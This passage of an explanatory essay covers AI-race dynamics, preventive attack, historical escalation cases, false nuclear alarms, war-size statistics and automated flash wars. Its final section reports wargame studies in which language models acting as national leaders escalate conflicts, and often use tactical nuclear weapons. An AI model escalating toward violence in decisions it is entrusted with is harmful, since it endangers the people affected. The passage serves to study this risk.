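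- Its rivals think they can still win. This requires such a close race that nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

If rivals can steal American AI research, the United States gains little by racing, but if they cannot, they have a stronger reason to attack.

The evidence that governments would behave this way is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players don't have to live with the consequences of a war, and the game's designers tell them how powerful the technology will be.

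#### What the choice depends on

Racing can be tempting even when everybody knows it is dangerous. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it races. But if an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, restraint would be safer.

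They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A state should hold back if q is above one in nine, so with these numbers it needs very little trust.

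The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to being the only state to race. If it were 9, each state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If it were above 10, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low figure because they think even the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. Someone who expects to control a superintelligence safely would choose a much higher figure. A separate RAND model also treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and the perceived risks.

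If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, governments have much less reason to attack a rival's project or to race. Both arguments imply that racing is a mistake. The danger is greatest if governments believe that superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage but do not believe in the risks of pursuing it.

### How likely an attack on an AI project is

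*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, is the most direct study of the question. It sets out variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

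The commitment model helps to explain this, because the two states differ on almost everything that matters to the decision:

- **Knowledge of the shift:** A state with AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, and the system may turn out to be disappointing.
- **Present strength:** The state with the monopoly may be at the height of its power, like the Māori tribes with muskets. The other state is probably already behind.
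- **Chance of success:** The state with the monopoly could use AGI to find and disable its rival's project. The other state would have to use ordinary weapons and spies against a larger AI industry.
- **Cost:** Either could face nuclear retaliation, unless AGI had given the first state a way to prevent it.
- **Expected treatment:** Both fear what a stronger rival would do. If a state expects the winner to overthrow its government, it may accept much greater risks than if it expects to lose some trade and influence.

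The stronger state is therefore more likely to attack than the desperate one. But even the stronger state may let its chance pass, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. A weaker state may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to put them to better use.

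But Rendall and colleagues note that in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a worse strategic position. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

All of this depends on what leaders believe. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the AI race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It also describes an awkward choice for government advisers. If they explain how powerful AI could become, leaders may prepare for the risks but may also find preventive attacks more attractive.

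It is hard to tell what China's leaders believe about advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assumes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China will follow American progress closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. It also reports that doubts about whether today's language models can grow into superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing, quoting President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

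### Slow adoption, diffusion and espionage

A state that built a far better AI system would still have to change its armed forces before it became stronger. Fearon gives the example of an AI that produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Someone still has to build the factories, buy the parts, train the operators and rewrite the plans, and each step involves people with different interests. He suggests that the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, which depends as much on good government as on good AI.

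These delays give rivals time to catch up. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved gradually, other states could develop and adopt it too, and the first state to do so would gain no decisive advantage. Jackson (2026) makes a similar point in his title, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. A country that is second to build advanced AI could still do better at using it well over the longer term.

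Theft could shorten a lead further. A trained model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state attackers. Soviet spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project. However, a stolen model is less useful to a country without the chips to run it on a large scale, and in a very fast race it might be obsolete within three months.

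The case for slow change is strong for tanks, ships and factories but weaker for cyber operations, where a new ability can be a piece of software that works the day it is finished. It is also weaker if AI systems can do much of the design and management that now slows armies down. Slow adoption also carries a risk, because if a leading state will need five years to turn AGI into military power, its rivals can see the shift coming and have five years in which to attack.

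### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps wants to shorten the murky period before AGI, but her argument also requires enough openness for governments to follow each other's test results, use of computing power and other signs of progress, even if the systems themselves stay secret.

She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. She imagines governments and companies simulating a crisis on separate systems that share some assumptions and formats. A government considering a blockade, for example, could see how its rival was likely to interpret it. If both sides' systems gave roughly similar forecasts, leaders would have a common starting point for talks.

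Fearon's chapter in the same collection gives a good reason to doubt this. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions against events, but wars between great powers are so rare that forecasters have almost no results to check. It would be hard to tell whether an AI's forecast of a war over Taiwan was better than a general's, and leaders might trust the AI anyway. Kreps acknowledges that AI errors could lead to escalation if leaders relied too much on AI.

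The openness she assumes is also hard to obtain because, as she recognises, a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Without openness, speed would bring few of the benefits she wants and would make each shift in power more abrupt. Her argument supports transparency more strongly than it supports racing.

### Restraint and resilience

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals before they felt a need to attack. It could leave their nuclear deterrents alone, share some benefits of AI, let them observe its largest projects, or fit its own chips with controls that limit what it can do. Mueller groups these measures under "reassure and reward", because they aim to make peace more attractive than an attack.

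Reassurance faces the commitment problem again, since a promise made during the race may be worthless after it. It works best if the leader gives up something it cannot easily take back. It also assumes that the people who make the promise will still be in charge. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to seize power at home, so a rival would have to trust an American company or a faction of the American government as well as the president.

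Public statements can undermine reassurance too. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He meant this as a way to protect democracy, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to subdue China. Promises about how a state will use its AI also don't reassure a rival that mainly fears the state will lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues recommend joint research on AI safety partly for this reason. The research would make whoever develops advanced AI first less likely to cause a disaster, and it might succeed even if the two countries could not agree on limits. The proposal assumes that they can share safety methods without giving away much that would help a rival build stronger systems.

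Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that requires less of a leading state's rivals. It is inspired by the Cold War, when nuclear rivalry became more stable as each superpower built forces that could survive an attack. The strategy would make the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little, and would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquired them. Its aim is for the United States to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

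The strategy assumes that a country can survive being second. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, this is reasonable for the United States, which has a large and varied nuclear force. But if one state could gain a decisive advantage within months, other states might not have time to develop the countermeasures.

Resilience also has to cover many targets. Mueller points out that an attacker can look for whatever a defender has left exposed, and that a government pays for most protection in advance, which may slow AI progress. MAIM would deter racing by leaving data centres vulnerable, while Rideout would protect them so that nobody gains by attacking. A government that tried to do both would weaken each, since its rivals could no longer threaten the data centres it protected.

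## How a local incident becomes a wider war

Between 1931 and the summer of 1937, Japanese and Chinese soldiers clashed many times in northern China, and each time the fighting died down. The clash at the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing in July 1937 also began with a few shots at night, but it led to a war that lasted eight years and became part of the Second World War. Incidents are common and very few of them spread, so the difficulty is explaining why those few do.

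### The steps from incident to war

A government often has to respond to an incident before it knows whether anyone intended it. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing about 260 men. An American naval court blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. Some later investigators thought a fire in a coal bunker was more likely. The United States had other reasons to fight, above all Spain's brutal war against Cuban rebels, so the explosion probably hastened the war more than it caused it. The first major battle took place on 1 May in the Philippines, on the other side of the world from Havana.

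Misreading an incident is more dangerous when military plans depend on moving first. Germany's 1914 plan required its army to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising, which left little time for diplomacy. Van Evera (1984) connects such plans to a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. But governments sometimes gave up a military advantage for political reasons. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, President Poincaré insisted on this so that an accidental clash could not make France look like the aggressor to its own people or to Britain.

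Local commanders may also act without permission. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow. Officials in Washington had to guess whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered it.

Leaders who know an incident was minor may still be afraid to let it pass. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein quotes President Kennedy telling his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Instead, he had publicly ruled them out, so he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A public warning can deter an opponent, but if it fails, the leader who gave it will find it harder to back down.

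Alliances can then bring in countries that had no part in the original quarrel. In 1914 Russia supported Serbia against Austria-Hungary, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, France was allied with Russia, and Germany's invasion of Belgium brought in Britain. An alliance gives a government a reason to fight, but the government still decides whether to do so. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914, then joined the other side in 1915. The same alliances had existed during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, which did not spread to the great powers. History News Network credits the British foreign secretary with settling those wars, at least temporarily.

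### The Marco Polo Bridge, July 1937

A 1901 treaty allowed Japan to station troops along the railway between Beijing and the coast. On the night of 7 July 1937, some of these troops were on exercise near the walled town of Wanping when they exchanged fire with Chinese soldiers. Historians still don't know who fired first. A Japanese private was missing at roll call, so his officers demanded to search the town, and the Chinese refused.

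The private had only lost his way, and he soon returned. The Japanese told the Chinese authorities this at about two in the morning, but by then they had a new demand, to find the soldiers who had fired at them. Before dawn was over, both sides were shooting again.

Local commanders nearly settled the matter on 11 July, when they agreed to a ceasefire under which the Chinese would apologise, punish those responsible and hand the defence of Wanping to a police force. But a Japanese brigade commander disobeyed orders and kept shelling the town for three hours.

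On the same day, the government in Tokyo approved large reinforcements. General Ishiwara Kanji of the army general staff had argued against war in China because he wanted Japan to prepare for war against the Soviet Union. Other officers feared a Chinese offensive and thought that one hard blow would make China give way. The war minister told the emperor that the fighting would be over in about a month.

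China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, made a similar choice and sent divisions of his central army into the province around Beijing, although a 1935 agreement barred them from it. He had repeatedly given way to Japan since 1931, but on 17 July he declared that China had reached the limit of its endurance. Each government presented its own troop movements as a precaution and treated the other's as preparation for an attack.

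After two more clashes on 25 and 26 July, Japan launched a general offensive around Beijing. In August the war spread to Shanghai, about 1,000 kilometres to the south. Japan captured Nanjing, the Chinese capital, in December. In January 1938 the Japanese government announced that it would no longer negotiate with Chiang.

This case includes nearly all the steps except alliances, since no other country was bound to fight for either side. But the private's disappearance explains very little of the escalation, because he was back within hours and the full offensive began three weeks later. In those weeks both governments had several opportunities to stop, but each thought a firm response was safer than another concession.

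### The *Panay* and Khalkhin Gol

On 12 December 1937, Japanese naval aircraft bombed and sank the American gunboat USS *Panay* on the Yangtze river near Nanjing, killing three people and wounding more than forty. The *Panay* had large American flags painted on its awnings, and the weather was clear. Japan said its pilots had mistaken the ship for a Chinese transport, but many American officers did not believe this.

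An attack on a warship was a much more serious provocation than a missing private, but it didn't lead to war. Japan's foreign minister apologised the next day, before he received the American protest. The Japanese navy removed the officer responsible for the air units, and Japan later paid about $2.2 million in compensation. President Roosevelt considered seizing Japanese assets and sent a naval officer to London to discuss a possible blockade, but he accepted the apology on 25 December.

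Both governments wanted to avoid a war over the *Panay*. Japan was already fighting one war and bought most of its oil from the United States. Few Americans thought their interests in China were worth fighting for. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted by only 209 to 188 against taking up a constitutional amendment that would have required a referendum before most declarations of war. Japan gave up little by apologizing and paying some money, whereas Chiang could have satisfied the Japanese army only by giving up more control over northern China.

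The fighting at Khalkhin Gol in 1939 is a harder case because both sides had already killed thousands of soldiers when they stopped. Japan's client state Manchukuo and the Soviet Union's ally Mongolia disagreed about whether their border followed the Khalkha river or a line about 20 kilometres east of it. In May, Mongolian and Manchukuoan horsemen skirmished in the disputed strip. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, had recently told its commanders to decide for themselves where unclear borders lay. In June it bombed an airfield deep inside Mongolia without asking Tokyo, and Tokyo then forbade further raids.

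In August the Soviet general Georgy Zhukov surrounded and destroyed most of a Japanese division. The battles probably caused more than 40,000 casualties altogether. The Kwantung Army wanted to counter-attack, but Tokyo ordered it to stop and replaced its commander. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire on 15 September.

The fighting did not spread, although the conditions for a wider war were present. Local commanders had disobeyed orders, the Japanese army had been humiliated, and an alliance had brought in the Soviet Union. But most of Japan's army was in China, and on 23 August Germany, which Tokyo had counted on as a partner against the Soviet Union, signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin. The Soviet Union also had reasons to stop. Zhukov's troops halted at the border that Mongolia claimed, and on 17 September other Soviet forces invaded Poland.

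The size of the provocation therefore doesn't explain which incidents spread. Japan's leaders thought they could beat China quickly, but they knew they could not beat the United States or the Soviet Union quickly while fighting in China. They also rewarded their officers' disobedience with reinforcements in 1937, then regained control of them in 1939, when obedience suited them. The terms available mattered too, because a dispute over a gunboat or a strip of grassland was easier to settle than one over control of northern China.

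### How the war in China became part of a world war

The war in China took more than four years to merge with the war in Europe. Japan could not defeat Chiang, who moved his government far inland and received supplies from abroad, some of them by a railway through French Indochina. After Germany defeated France, Japan sent troops into northern Indochina in September 1940 to close the railway, and in the same month it signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. The United States responded by restricting exports to Japan. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in 1941, the United States cut off its oil, and Japan decided to attack.

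China formally declared war on Japan, Germany and Italy on 9 December 1941, two days after Pearl Harbor. Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December. These declarations joined the wars in Asia and Europe.

The shots at the bridge led to this result only through a long series of decisions. Japan could have accepted a limited settlement in 1937, negotiated with Chiang in 1938 or stayed out of Indochina in 1940. But each decision to continue made it harder to stop, because Japan's leaders did not want to give up what so many soldiers had died for. Khalkhin Gol also affected the course of the war, although the fighting there stayed local. Japan's defeat there strengthened the argument for expanding to the south, and in 1941 Japan did not join Germany's attack on the Soviet Union.

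### False alarms and a stray missile

Since 1945, the most frightening mishaps have involved warning systems. A government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to launch its own.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers at the North American air defence command and other centres contacted the satellite and radar crews, who saw no missiles. Within about six minutes the officers decided the alarm was false. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers.

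During the Soviet missile alarm of September 1983, Stanislav Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no power to launch anything himself. As War on the Rocks explains, he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with a single missile. The satellite system then reported four more, still far too few to disarm the Soviet Union. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would probably have waited for the radars, but they would have lost one of their few checks.

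On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but on the radar it resembled a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his commanders, for the first time. He and his military advisers had followed the rocket until it was clearly heading away from Russia. Some Russian specialists doubt that he was ever close to ordering a launch.

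On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It was unarmed and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it from launch, and Pakistan's leaders chose to protest and demand an explanation. They had seen one missile, no explosion and no sign of a larger attack. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something seemed wrong. India took two days to admit the mistake and later dismissed three officers.

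Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, because the false attack on the screens was as large as a real one would have been. Independent sensors showed that the alarm was false. In 1983, 1995 and 2022, people could also see that the apparent attack made no sense as the start of a war. That judgement depends on the political situation. India and Pakistan had renewed a ceasefire along their disputed border a year before the 2022 missile accident. In May 2025, when they attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, Pakistan would have had much less reason to think that a missile from India was a mistake.

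### The case against accidental war

One serious objection, supported by the record of alarms that came to nothing, is that leaders who don't want a war usually find a way to avoid it. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for pre-emptive wars since 1816 and found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The attackers in those cases also had other motives. Reiter argued that striking first can hurt the attacker politically, since it may lose the support of its allies and its own public. France's decision to hold back its troops in 1914 fits this argument well.

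*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher best estimate, 29 percent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, but it counts both kinds of war together. Preventive wars probably account for most of the difference, since a government that wants to stop a rival's rise does not need a false alarm to attack.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the same objection about the First World War, the war most often called accidental. A. J. P. Taylor described it as a "war by timetable", in which military plans took over from diplomacy. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Robert Jervis summarises two of Trachtenberg's reasons for doubting this account. First, the continental powers gave remarkably little thought to what a settlement might look like, so the generals could hardly have overridden a serious attempt at peace. Second, moving towards war was part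 of the bargaining, because only the danger of war could make the other side compromise.

Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who reply to Trachtenberg in the same collection, blame Germany much more than he does. Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because Russia was becoming stronger. All three still describe governments that knew the risks they were taking, so their disagreement does not support the idea of accidental war. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, likewise says that modern research attributes the war to deliberate choices, and criticizes theories of deterrence and bargaining for still relying on the possibility of accidental war.

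Pottinger and Turpin (2024), who want stronger deterrence around Taiwan, argue that a military mishap might serve as a pretext for a war but would not cause it. If they are right, a collision between two warplanes could lead to war only if one government already wants to fight.

The Marco Polo Bridge incident supports them in part. Tokyo and Chiang both acted deliberately, so the war was not an accident in the strict sense. But Tokyo had no plan to start a full-scale war against China that July, and Ishiwara was trying to prevent one. An incident can matter a great deal even if every later step is deliberate, and without this one the two governments would not have faced the same choices that month. They might have fought in 1938 or 1939 anyway, or Japan might have turned north as Ishiwara wanted.

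Trachtenberg's second reason, that leaders compromise because they fear losing control, also has the awkward implication that there is some real chance of losing it, since the fear would otherwise be unfounded. Jervis notes that when both sides would regard war as a disaster, as in the Cold War, the danger of inadvertent war matters more than that of calculated war.

Nuclear weapons also strengthen the objection. Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), compares them to a crystal ball because they let leaders foresee the world after escalation. He suggests that the emperors of 1914 might have been more careful if they had seen themselves without thrones in 1918. Such foresight should make leaders look harder for a way out of a crisis, as long as they have time and don't think missiles are already in the air.

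### Near misses and the size of wars

One reply is that some crises that ended peacefully nearly became wars. A passage quoted on Dickinson College's *Cuban Missile Crisis* page lists unauthorised military acts, misread signals and intelligence failures in 1962, and questions whether anyone can manage such a crisis. When the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy decided not to bomb the missile site responsible, although his advisers had earlier agreed on that response. A report from the United States Institute of Peace argues that the crisis could have ended very differently under another president.

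Near misses are hard to interpret. When a check works at the last moment, disaster was close only if no other check remained. In 1979, disaster would have required several separate sensors all to be wrong. In 1962, much more depended on a few tired people, and historians can't know whether different people would have made the same decisions.

The other reply is based on the sizes of wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, noticed in the 1940s that most interstate wars are fairly small, while a few are so large that they dominate the total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates it with people's heights. If Americans' heights had this kind of distribution but the same average as now, most people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

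Clauset tested Richardson's idea on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed more than 16 million. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the data fit a power law, in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−1.53</sup>. Under this law, about 30 percent of these wars should kill at least ten times that minimum, and about 9 percent at least a hundred times. In Clauset's model, any given century has a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War.

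The relative peace since 1945 is consistent with the model. Most of the histories that Clauset simulated contained a period with as few large wars as 1940 to 2003. He estimates that the pattern would have to last about another century to be clear evidence of change.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found that large wars usually become large because the fighting intensifies after they begin, not because they start with very heavy fighting or last unusually long. Each further year of a war carries about a 10 percent risk that annual deaths will roughly double, and about a 1 percent risk that they will grow at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tend to wind down, but large interstate wars show no such tendency.

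Clauset and colleagues found that wars were as likely to intensify as to subside. Many bargaining theories assume that fighting mainly teaches each side how strong the other is, which should usually make wars less intense. The researchers suggest that commitment problems may partly explain why this often doesn't happen, which would fit Japan's refusal to negotiate with Chiang in 1938.

Their evidence on interstate wars is thin, with only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars, all since 1946. To reproduce the sizes of interstate wars, they multiplied the initial death toll in their civil war model by 20 and, in the best-fitting version, let the intensity change twice as often. The model therefore matches history partly because of these adjustments.

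Law & Liberty quotes the political scientist Bear Braumoeller as saying that the outcomes of wars are consistent with a process in which only chance separates a small war from a very large one. In a talk at West Point, described in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Speaker Series*, he said that war has far more potential to escalate than most people realise, "and we don't know why".

A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo calls Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes weak. He found no statistically significant change in the pattern since the Second World War, but very large wars are so rare that a real change would be hard to detect. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well as a power law and can give different odds for the largest wars.

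Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts that interstate war has not become rarer since 1816 but is less resigned to it than Braumoeller. He credits American mediation with limiting escalation between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002, and deterrence with containing North Korea since 1953. He also points to seventeen years with almost no interstate war, but that period ended within months of the essay's publication, when Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020.

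These statistics address only part of the objection. They cover wars that had already begun, so they cannot show how often an accident starts one, and they count deaths rather than the number of countries involved. They do suggest that leaders should not expect a war to stay small just because it began small. Reiter and Trachtenberg expect leaders to find a way out, but it is probably easier to take before the first battle than after it.

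### An illustrative calculation

Even if very few incidents spread, the risk can add up. Suppose that serious incidents between major powers occur at an average rate of λ a year and that a share *s* of them spread into a wider war. Over *T* years, the expected number that spread is λ*sT*. If incidents occur independently and the rate and the share stay constant, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−λ*sT*).

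If there are two incidents a year and 1 percent of them spread, the expected number of wider wars over 20 years is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 33 percent. With six incidents a year, that chance is 70 percent. All these inputs are invented. The table shows how much the answer for 20 years depends on *s*, the share of incidents that spread.

| Share of incidents that spread | Two incidents a year | Six incidents a year |
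|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 percent | 33 percent | 70 percent |
| 5 percent | 86 percent | more than 99 percent |

Researchers could try to count incidents, although governments hide some of them. The share that spread is much harder to estimate because so few have. The four nuclear-age mishaps described above all ended peacefully, but even if half of all such mishaps led to war, four in a row would end peacefully more than 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, a hundred peaceful endings in a row would still be compatible with almost 3 percent of mishaps leading to war. If that share did lead to war and two incidents happened each year, a wider war within 20 years would be more likely than not.

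The share of incidents that spread also differs between calm periods and crises. Suppose that 40 incidents occur in 20 years. Thirty-six happen in calm periods and each has a 0.1 percent chance of spreading, while four happen during crises and each has a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one spreads is about 37 percent, and more than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the four incidents during crises. If eight of the 40 happened during crises, the chance would rise to about 58 percent. A shift in the balance of power that kept governments in crisis more of the time could therefore make accidents more dangerous without making them more common.

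## How automation changes the course of a crisis

When an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by accident in 2022, Pakistan's leaders had time to consider why anyone would start a war with a single unarmed missile. A computer programmed to retaliate against every incoming missile would have fired back before they could do so. No government admits to letting a computer make such a decision, but armed forces already let computers make smaller, faster ones. Many writers fear that these decisions could turn a clash into a war before the leaders on either side hear about it.

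### How a clash could outrun its commanders

Warships have had automatic defences for decades, because a person can't react in time to a missile flying just above the waves. In automatic mode, a computer identifies the threat, chooses a weapon and fires unless an operator stops it. AI can extend this to far more decisions. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) describes systems that pick out thousands of targets, rank them and assign weapons in moments. It predicts that armies will let such systems act on their own at least some of the time, because armies that don't use AI will lose to those that do.

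These systems make mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had only seconds to question the computer's classification. Britain was an ally, so nobody shot back. If two enemies had similar systems, one system might return fire after the other's mistake, and the exchange might then continue. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear that this could cause a "flash war". It also describes a slower danger, in which military planners rely on AI recommendations that they can't explain and that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

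In a hypothetical crisis, two fleets automatically answer each other's attacks according to fixed rules. Each reply takes ten seconds, but the admirals need five minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt, so the fleets exchange 30 replies before the admirals can stop them. If each reply is 10 percent stronger than the attack before it, the last is about 17 times as strong as the original attack. If each is 10 percent weaker, the last is only about 4 percent as strong as the original.

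Whether a clash between automated systems grows depends on their rules for retaliation, and the faster they act, the further it can grow before anyone changes those rules. Even a rule of exact retaliation is unsafe, because if each side's sensors overestimate the damage by 10 percent, each reply will be 10 percent stronger than the last.

Real fleets would run out of missiles well before the thirtieth reply. An American destroyer has about 90 launch tubes, and reloading them usually means returning to port. Software has no such limit, so cyber operations are the closest match to the example. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that operators could lose control of AI agents built for hacking, and that the effects could spread more widely than anyone intended. But it expects governments to keep holding back for fear of escalation.

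### The flash crash of 2010

Most writers use the same example, which comes from the stock market. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American fund manager began to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. Its program sold faster when others traded more, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund manager's program sold faster still.

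American regulators later found that in one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent. Economists still disagree about how much to blame the fund manager, the high-speed traders and a man in London who had been placing large orders he meant to cancel.

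A safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within about 20 minutes most share prices were close to normal. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share.

Nobody can pause both sides of a battle at once, as the exchange in Chicago paused trading for everyone. Each government could build a pause into its own weapons, but the side that paused first might lose a ship, and nobody can cancel a sinking afterwards. The buyers who ended the crash came back because they thought the shares were worth more than the price, and no similar force pulls a war back to normal. Fear of a larger war is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but it works only on people who know what is happening.

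The comparison may also overstate the danger of automation. Traders connect their programs to a common market because they want to trade with strangers all day. Navies have no such reason to let their weapons respond freely to each other, and they can restrict automatic fire to incoming missiles or to a small area around a ship. A system that only shoots down missiles can't bombard a port, though it can still waste ammunition or hit the wrong aircraft.

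### Wargames with machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at RAND in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to show resolve. A government that raised autonomy for this reason in a real crisis would give up some control when it needed it most.

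One game can show that something is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it would happen, and the designers had to decide in advance how the machines would behave. Wong and colleagues called for wargames on more scenarios. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, concludes more broadly that people will have to deter machines and machines will have to deter each other. A captain might sail close to a rival ship to warn it off. A human officer can recognise this as a warning, while a machine may register only that a hostile ship has come within range.

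#### Language models as leaders

More recent studies let AI make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some games, often through arms races. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

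The result depended on how people used the models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame study, and these substantially reduced escalation. This is reassuring for careful users, but it also means that careless or aggressive users could probably increase escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention publicly and chose an action privately, so they could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

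All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as an important threshold, but they often crossed it. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

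In 95 percent of the same study's games, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by putting them on alert. This figure has circulated in the press, but it is not the share of games that ended in nuclear strikes.

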